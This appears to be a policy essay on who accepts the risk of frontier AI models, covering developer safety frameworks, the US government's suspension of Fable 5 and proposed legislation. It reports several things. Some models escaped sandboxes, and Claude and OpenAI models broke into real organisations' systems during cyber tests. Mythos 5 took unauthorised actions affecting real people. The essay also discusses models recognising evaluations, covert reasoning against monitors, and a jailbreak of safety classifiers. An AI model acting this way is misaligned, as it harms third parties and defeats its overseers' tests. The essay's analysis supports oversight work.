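Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that general promise in February 2026. It now separates its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. It still promises to delay in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research.

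A reactor operator couldn't justify weak containment by pointing to a worse plant in another country. AI developers have a stronger case for pointing to their rivals, because a user whom one developer turns away can often go to another. But every developer can make the same argument, which would leave nobody responsible for the total risk. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

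Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Many of the changes were clarifications, and some gave the trust more power. But a company that misses its own requirement can also loosen it. Anthropic (2026) records in its public change log that it once finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that frequent deadlines led to rushed, poorer tests. That may well be right, but a licence holder would have had to persuade a regulator to allow the change.

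The most disputed threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic treats a model as crossing it if the model could replace the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI helps to double the overall pace of progress. In July it clarified that the second test compares progress with its earlier pace, not with what it would have been without AI. If progress would have halved without AI tools, and the tools only restore the old pace, the model does not meet the test. Anthropic measures progress this way because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement.

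The threshold's wording affects outside scrutiny. Anthropic promises an external review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model over this threshold and the company has removed important information from the public version. In November it decided that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was below the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) objects to that decision in his review *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times and possibly by as much as three. This does not prove that the model crossed the threshold, especially as METR's figure may not measure the same thing. But 1.9 is close enough to two that the answer depends on the wording, which Anthropic had changed four months before its decision.

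The evidence for an earlier decision was thin too. In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of its junior researchers. The model had become too good for most of the tests to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out.

### What Europe and California require

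The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. For each large-scale risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one must be a tier that the model has not reached. The signatory must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for mistakes in testing and safeguards that fail. It may develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict or withdraw it.

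OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its practices fit European and Californian requirements. The framework includes a section on deciding whether a risk is acceptable and tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

The Code sets no level of tolerable risk. Each company chooses its own risk tiers and safety margin, much as a Norwegian oil company chooses its own acceptance criteria. But the oil company must then wait for the regulator's consent. An AI developer normally has to report on its model to the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, but does not need a reply before selling it.

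California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and concentrates on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework that covers:

- its thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it tests for them
- its safeguards, and how it reviews them before deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
- its use of outside evaluators
- its internal governance

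With each new frontier model, a developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators took part. It must report serious safety incidents to the state and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models used internally. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but it may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't set a maximum probability of catastrophe that a developer may accept.

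### The argument behind a "low" rating

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards against misuse and is open to everyone. Only approved organisations can use Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The company rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". This is the risk that a model with access to important systems might sabotage them, for instance by corrupting safety research or the training of its successors, and so make a later catastrophe more likely.

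This rating had been rising since February, when it was "very low". In an April update on a model called Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the risk as very low but higher than before, and in August it raised the rating to "low". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* for the next version, Mythos 5.1, reported somewhat stronger covert abilities but left the rating unchanged. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic again assessed what the new model added to the August case.

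That case is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). It is in effect a safety case built on eight main claims, and it is more formal than the company's treatment of weapons and automated research, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* observes. Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds: misbehaviour it already knows about, unknown severe misalignment that appears in many situations, and unknown severe misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each kind, it multiplies the chance that the problem exists by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm that safeguards would miss. With invented figures, where 1 stands for a full catastrophe:

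- known: 1 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001
- unknown and widespread: 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005
- unknown and confined to particular situations: 0.2 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.00002
- total: 0.00053, or about 1 in 1,900

Anthropic's first claim, which supports most of the others, is that current models are unlikely to be good at reasoning and acting covertly, so a dangerous plan would probably leave traces that people or automated monitors could see. If that is wrong, clean test results would be weaker evidence of safety and the monitors would catch less. In the example, raising the chance of widespread misalignment to 0.1 and assuming that safeguards miss all of the harm brings the total to about 1 in 100.

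Anthropic acknowledges that models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes. It concluded that its claims supported a rating of very low risk, but chose "low" to allow for uncertainty. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks "low" is probably right but finds several steps in the argument weak. He particularly doubts that ruling out eight listed pathways to disaster is much evidence about the risk from unlisted ones.

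### Tests that the model may recognise

Some of the new evidence on Mythos 5.2 was encouraging. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that, in controlled tests, the model was less likely to leave its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

It is less clear how far such tests predict behaviour in real use. Anthropic's own investigations found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are more aware of their situation than its other recent models, as cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes. Such a model may recognise that it is being tested. It can do so and still behave as it would anywhere else. If it doesn't, the tests lose much of their value. Suppose that testers run 1,000 scenarios and see no serious misbehaviour:

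- if all 1,000 count, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 0.3 per cent
- if the model recognises 900 of them as tests and only the other 100 count, the limit is about 3 per cent

Anthropic's own measurements suggest that awareness of being tested affects the model's behaviour. The company examined the model's internal workings during automated audits and found that in 43 per cent of transcripts, this awareness was linked to a concrete choice the model made. The figure for Opus 5.5, another recent Claude model, was 36 per cent. But cheema complains that the company barely estimates whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made. Without that estimate, nobody can tell how much to discount the reassuring results.

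Under the company's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployments based on these assessments. The chief executive and the officer both approve the risk report on which the rating depends. A "low" rating also helps keep the decision with them. Relying on a marginal-risk argument would require approval from the board and the trust, but a company that considers a risk low in absolute terms has little need for that argument.

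The rating also assumes that safeguards work as the company believes. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against bioweapons requests did not run on its contractors' chats, which numbered 133 million according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This was a different kind of risk from misalignment, and Anthropic itself disclosed the gap. But for those 11 months its executives, like the officer who signed for the Nimrod, were accepting a risk they had not correctly identified.

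### OpenAI's "Critical" models

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, would have "Critical" cyber abilities. Broadly, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

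Eleven days later OpenAI said it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training, and was preparing a new version of the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal cyber tests. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and rates both Critical.

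OpenAI's "Critical" rating and Anthropic's "low" rating measure different things. OpenAI rated the cyberattack hazard, meaning what its models could do without safeguards, while Anthropic rated the misalignment risk left after safeguards. OpenAI's models could in principle have a lower residual risk than Anthropic's. The "Critical" rating doesn't show whether OpenAI had reduced the risk enough to release its models.

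OpenAI deserves some credit for the rating, since a lower one would have made release easier. The Osprey's managers also chose the less convenient figure for its gears. But OpenAI also decides which safeguards are sufficient at the Critical level, and its chief executive can accept the remaining risk.

### Outside evaluators and their access

METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Still, a reviewer who works only from the company's document can find a bad argument more easily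 than a missing fact. Anthropic has since announced wider access for independent evaluators, and METR expects different terms in future.

Anthropic's formal rules for external review are stricter. Reviewers may have no financial interest in the company, the trust must approve the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic may restrict only the publication of confidential information. However, the board and the trust receive the report after executives have approved it, and Anthropic sends it to the reviewers within a week of sending it to them. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment, so their review can come too late to affect the decision. The company hopes to move the review earlier. The trust can demand a review of any report but had not done so for the August one, according to Mowshowitz.

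Even limited outside scrutiny can reveal problems that a developer has missed. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cyber tests. A test supplier's setup had mistakenly connected the models to the internet, although their instructions said they were in a simulation. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and thought it had found every case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how, while gathering transcripts for METR in August, the company found a fourth incident in a set that its search had missed. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Similarly, the oil company that discovered its missing shutdown valves did so while preparing a document for a regulator.

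Testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has also caused harm. In July the institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests.

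In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the test for AISI in simulated conditions. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar behaviour in other companies' models. A developer therefore can't safely dismiss a bad test result just because the model believed that nobody real was involved.

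AISI can publish such findings, but it is a research body rather than a regulator, and METR is a private organisation. Both depend largely on developers for early access to models. They can challenge a developer's decision to release a model, but they cannot block the release.

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA confirmed that Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf could speak to FAA officials at any time. Employees who talk to AI evaluators have no equivalent protection. SB 53 protects safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, but it does not give the same protection to staff who tell a private evaluator such as METR.

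### Should developers have the final say?

One good argument for letting developers sign off their own risk is that they know much more about their models than anyone else does, including models that outsiders have never seen. The August report revealed Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which Anthropic planned to use only internally. A licence that applied only to public releases would not have covered it.

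AI developers release models quickly. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 ten weeks after Mythos 5.1, and at that rate it would release seven more versions during an 18-month review like those planned for American reactors. The science is also immature. Anthropic gave up fixed lists of tests and safeguards partly because they went out of date, and a regulator would have had the same trouble.

Developers' knowledge of their own models is a reason for them to write the assessment and for regulators to see more of it, but it doesn't show that developers should also decide whether to accept the risk. The argument that the science is immature is weaker still, because if nobody can measure the risk well, the developer's own rating of "low" is also unreliable. The hardest objection for a licensing system to meet is that it would be too slow, though a regulator could concentrate on models that cross a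 danger threshold, as ONR does with the most serious changes to a reactor.

Critics point first to a conflict of interest, because the executives who accept the risk are also responsible for revenue and for keeping up with rivals. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's threshold decisions "a function of vibes", although he thinks most of them turn out well. He expects that if any leading developer's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way around it.

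A second problem is that nobody has agreed how much risk is tolerable. Anthropic's policy puts no number on "low". If a catastrophe would kill 10 million people, a 1 in 100,000 chance per year means 100 expected deaths a year, and a 1 in 1,000 chance means 10,000. Two honest companies could call both risks "low". The FAA's limits for aircraft failures are only rough, but an engineer can at least show that a design fails to meet them.

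Most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe are outsiders who never agreed to the risk, and some have never used the product. The Robens committee favoured self-regulation for most British workplaces but still wanted licences for plants that held highly dangerous materials. Anthropic accepts much of this reasoning, and says in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough. Until that happens, Anthropic's own executives make the decision.

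## Government power to stop an AI model

In June 2026 the US government overrode a developer's decision to accept the risk of its own model for the first time. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national's access to the model. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it switched the model off for everyone until 1 July. American law had no procedure for stopping an unsafe AI model, so the department used export controls. Politicians and companies have since proposed several alternatives to export controls, but none had become law by early December. The European Union and China already have legal powers to keep a model off the market.

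### The June order

A week before the release, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' abilities in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed a certain threshold and so count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

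Under section 3(c), this part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model. The developer would still accept the risk after giving the government a chance to challenge it. The voluntary framework did not yet exist on 9 June.

### The risk that Anthropic accepted

Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would usually still be far from anything dangerous.

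In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic repeated what it had said at launch, that perfect resistance to jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) was probably impossible. It had also said that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak one day, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic aimed to make such jailbreaks difficult to find and to catch misuse through monitoring. It had described the residual risk openly and accepted it.

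It is less clear what the government had accepted. Officials had helped to test the safeguards before the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* quotes a source close to Anthropic as saying that the company told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection. A source in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said that Anthropic had received the government's approval. But failing to object to a release is not the same as accepting its risk, and no rule at the time made any official responsible for accepting a model's risk.

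### The directive of 12 June

Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. At least five other companies called officials. The next day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without saying what it was.

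Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to either model. Users lost Fable by about 10 p.m. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where there is a physical chokepoint. That is a good objection to controls on models that people can download, but Fable was available only through services that Anthropic could switch off, and the order took effect in under five hours.

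Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its product ahead of safety. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a threat because they did not exceed Mythos's level.

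Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws. It later tested other models, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that all of them, including Anthropic's own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. Anthropic also argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers could hardly release anything.

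The comparison with weaker models is strong evidence that Amazon's finding added little danger, but it is less useful for judging whether the rest of Fable's safeguards would hold. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic had judged the version without safeguards too dangerous for the public, so Fable was only as safe as its safeguards. An official who had just learned of one way past them couldn't know within a day whether there were worse ones. That uncertainty is a better reason for a short pause for testing than for an open-ended ban.

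At Davis-Besse and after the first 737 MAX crash, American regulators wanted proof of danger before they stopped anything. The Commerce Department stopped Fable first and worked through the evidence with Anthropic afterwards. If this was a mistake, it was much less harmful than a crash, but developers still found automated work frozen halfway through, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

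### How Fable came back

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of American organisations. Fable 5 still needed clearance from the Pentagon and the NSA, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon*. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. A block rate of 99 per cent is less reassuring against somebody who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success:

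- chance of getting through in one attempt: 1 per cent
- chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts: 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent

Monitoring might catch such a user first, and Anthropic said the few answers that got through were not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the risk to the public changed little between 12 and 30 June.

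Anthropic promised officials earlier access to important models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for government tests. According to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), Lutnick said the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. This explanation does not address how much risk remained or why it was acceptable.

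### Was access to Fable an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. The department had used such letters to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises two main doubts about Lutnick's order. First, the regulation he cited concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, but the order covered foreign nationals from everywhere. Second, export law treats the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but Fable's users never received the technology, since they saw the model's answers and not its weights, the numbers that make up the model. The department had previously classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

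People can reverse-engineer the machine-readable form of ordinary software, and the rules on release do not cover that. This weakens one reply the department could make, that a rival can distill a model by asking it an enormous number of questions and training its own model on the answers.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal authority plausible. He thinks the authority fits model weights best and might extend to particular answers that would help somebody build cyberattack tools. He finds a ban on all foreign access harder to defend, since the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. He also notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the law did not already cover it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June,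 a week before the government lifted the controls.

### No criterion, procedure or independent appeal

When EDF shut down its reactor at Hunterston, it could compare the cracks with a limit in its safety case, but Anthropic had no such limit. On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick 12 questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), including whether the department had tested all models against the same standard, what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted, and who would decide. A developer needs to know all of this before releasing a model.

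Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four things: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first, because weaker models could do the same. A shared scale would help, but Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so if officials used it to decide when to stop a model, they would be relying on a test written by the companies they oversee.

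There was also little formal procedure. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He said the government had made its own assessment of the risk, and pointed to CAISI as the body that does such work. Anthropic said it received no written details of the concern. A British safety inspector can also halt a machine immediately, but must state the danger in the notice, and the employer can appeal to a tribunal.

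American export rules allow appeals against many decisions, but the appeals go to the undersecretary who runs the same bureau, in this case Kessler. The 2018 export control act also exempts most decisions made under it from the usual statute on judicial review. In practice, Anthropic's recourse was to negotiate. Success may then depend on a company's relations with the administration, and Anthropic's had been bad since it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

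### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The companies at the White House meeting accepted it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks but defines neither term clearly. Officials encouraged companies to submit model versions as close to release as possible.

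Keeping the test itself secret makes sense, because developers could train a model to do badly on questions they had seen. That reason doesn't apply to the rules on who decides, how long a review takes and how a company can object. Keeping the threshold secret also prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA treats two rival companies alike.

The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anybody can download. The government can order a company to switch off a closed model, as it did with Fable, but it can't recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Review before release therefore matters more for an open model than for an equally capable closed one. This omission is easier to defend while the best open models are some months behind the best closed ones.

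Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know the bureau has tools to restrict their models if they don't follow the process in the June order. A developer can decline the review but then risks an export ban, so the framework is less voluntary than its name suggests. In June, before the framework existed, a source told Axios that the export-control letter to Anthropic amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime". OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 under government review in late June and said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

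### What Congress and the companies have proposed

| | Trigger | Who decides | What somebody must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| June framework | Model passes a classified threshold for cyber abilities | NSA director on coverage, developer on release | Nothing, because review is voluntary |
| House "kill switch" bill, July | Emergency, such as loss of control | Department of Homeland Security | Federal cybersecurity agency to write detailed rules |
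| Senate draft, September | Government judges an advanced model unsafe | Government, subject to challenge in federal court | Extent of the government's power still under negotiation |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court, at the government's request | Government must prove the risk to the court |

The House bill followed a testing accident in July, when a combination of OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of an internal cyber test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The bill would fine a company up to $2 million a day if it has no way to shut its model down, and up to $20 million a day if it disobeys a shutdown order (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

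The Senate draft goes further because it would let the government block a release without waiting for an emergency. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on negotiations between the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The draft would give developers a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests and had published no text by mid-September.

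Another bill would have created an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to models. Opponents blocked it in September, on the same day that AI companies signed a voluntary accord. The accord can bring officials information sooner, but it does not give them a veto. In October, Politico published the draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already under discussion, and Anthropic said it would rewrite a clause overriding state laws. Revised plans for two more bills, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, were released as outlines on 19 November, so their terms could still change considerably.

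These proposals differ most in who loses when the evidence is unclear. Suppose officials see a 10 per cent chance that a model would enable a catastrophe. The model would stay off the market if the developer had to show that it was safe, but the developer could release it if the government had to persuade a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic's draft would protect companies from another sudden order based on disputed evidence. But a court test could leave officials like the NRC staff at Davis-Besse, waiting for proof that they could get only through a shutdown. A court could instead allow a short halt on reasonable suspicion and require stronger evidence to extend it.

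### Powers already in law in Europe and China

In the European Union, a developer does not need approval to release a general-purpose model, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on such models. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through outside experts. If its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about large-scale risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

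Under the Act, the company accepts the residual risk itself, and the regulator can challenge that judgment. The Act sets no number for tolerable risk, so an argument like the one over Fable could happen in the EU too. But the company would have a right to be heard and could contest the regulator's decision in the EU's courts.

China requires more before release. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion or mobilise people has had to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The internet regulator had completed filings for 302 services by the end of 2024, so officials can process many models if the test is standardised enough.

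A 2024 technical standard sets pass marks for the test. A company draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate sample of questions that it should refuse. Much of the standard concerns political content, discrimination and other unlawful or harmful speech, so a model could pass and still be good at cyberattacks. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China.

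### Would drug-style approval work for AI?

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, ask whether the United States could approve AI models the way its Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto, meaning that the regulator uses the test results to decide whether the firm may continue. The veto makes the firm test more than it otherwise would, because the regulator usually has a higher standard than the firm. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so they want to keep the trust of the agency that will judge the next one. AI developers replace their models even faster, which should make this incentive stronger.

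Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI meets the other conditions that make drug approval work. A regulator needs something definite to approve, and a molecule stays the same after approval. People can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and either may change what it can do. It is then unclear when a modified model counts as new, or whether test results from the old one still apply. Aircraft manufacturers also keep changing their products, and aviation regulators deal with this by reviewing the changed parts. This can work for AI as well, but MCAS shows that an applicant may describe a dangerous change as minor.

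Their most serious objection is that the risk of an AI catastrophe is hard to measure. Doctors know many of the ways a drug can cause harm, and trials include enough patients to reveal the common ones. If a drug damages the liver of 1 patient in 1,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case. No comparable trial can measure how likely an AI model is to cause a catastrophe. Testers mostly look for dangers they have already imagined. Regulators made that mistake before 2008, when they tested financial institutions against too small a fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in tests than in use.

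Regulators approve reactors and airliners even though their worst accidents are also too rare to count. They estimate how often each part fails and combine the results. AI testers can measure some steps towards a disaster, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended network. The FDA also accepts indirect measures, such as whether a cancer drug shrinks tumours rather than whether patients live longer. But an indirect measure is useful only if it tracks the harm. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that AI has no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk, and think this may be the greatest obstacle.

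This obstacle is smaller for some hazards than for others. Anthropic settled much of the factual dispute over Fable by giving the same task to other models, and a competent government laboratory could have done this before the order. No comparably simple test shows whether a model would secretly sabotage its developer's research. Approval based on tests would therefore work better for cyberattack risks than for misalignment, at least for now.

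A regulator also has to know that the tests took place. Drug trials involve hospitals, outside scientists and a register of drugs under study, while AI developers do much of their testing in private. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with banking, where American agencies employ over 60,000 examiners. One counterargument is that laws created much of this visibility and could do the same for AI. But even the FDA struggles to get companies to do further studies once a drug is on sale. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 promises to carry out such studies. At Goliat, the Norwegian regulator had the same trouble after giving consent based on a promise of later work.

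Finally, the regulator must be able to catch developers who avoid approval. The leading AI companies are few and well known, and training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the owners of large data centres could report it. Both advantages would shrink if training became much cheaper. Companies might also move to countries with weaker rules, but Carpenter and Ezell are somewhat reassured by the history of drug regulation, which started out less strict in Europe than in the United States and became stricter.

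Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. The United States government gained the power to inspect drugs and remove them from sale in 1906, added review before sale in the 1930s, and in 1962 began requiring proof that drugs work. AI regulation could develop in a similar way, starting with registration and incident reports. But drug regulators often learned from disasters, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that an AI catastrophe might leave no chance to apply the lesson.

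Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, give the main reasons for acting before a model is released. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse, and models can spread quickly. They expect self-regulation to be insufficient and consider licensing as one option, though some of them worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The spread of models is the best argument for deciding before release, because an order to stop does nothing about copies that people have already stolen or downloaded.

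### Updates and use before release

Anthropic replaced Fable's classifier within about two weeks of learning of the jailbreak. If an approval had covered only the exact system on sale, the company would have needed permission to fix it. American reactor operators can make minor changes without asking permission, and AI rules could work similarly. A developer could strengthen safeguards immediately and tell the regulator afterwards, but would need approval to weaken them or to release a version that scored much higher on tests of dangerous abilities.

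Waiting times matter too. If models came ten weeks apart, like Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, and reviews started only when a model was finished:

- a 30-day review would take up 30/70, or 43 per cent, of the time between models
- a 45-day review would take up 45/70, or 64 per cent

A regulator could save time by starting on earlier versions, though it would then have to check that the finished model had not changed in some important way. Waiting for a nearly finished model, as the White House prefers, avoids this problem but makes the delay longer.

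It also means a company may have used a model internally for some time before the government sees it. Carpenter and Ezell note that an unsuccessful drug can sit safely on a shelf. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, however, and the company's staff may give it access to important systems. The attack on Hugging Face came from a test inside OpenAI. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a developer should need approval to start a large training run or to operate the data centre that stores the result.

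Before training there is no model to test, so a regulator could judge only the company, including its security, its plans for containing the model and its ability to shut the model down. British nuclear regulation similarly starts by licensing the operator, then adds hold points as the plant is built. For AI, the hold points could come before a large training run, before staff give a model wide access to the company's systems, and before release. As Stan describes the Senate draft, its blocking power applies only to release, so OpenAI would still have decided for itself whether to run the test that reached Hugging Face.

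## Studies that measure approval, delegation and self-regulation

Accident inquiries cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can show how a regulator missed a fault but not how often the same arrangement catches one. Finding that out requires measuring ordinary performance across many firms or decisions. Most studies that do this concern pollution, medicines or building work, where failures are common enough to count. None of the studies below compares regulator approval with self-acceptance as a whole, but several test something both depend on, such as whether checkers are honest and companies keep their promises.

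### Who pays the checker

The best experiment took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where factories with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit since 1996. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who measures its pollution on three visits and reports to the state pollution board. An auditor could not work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that typically cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The board thought the reports were unreliable and barely reviewed them.

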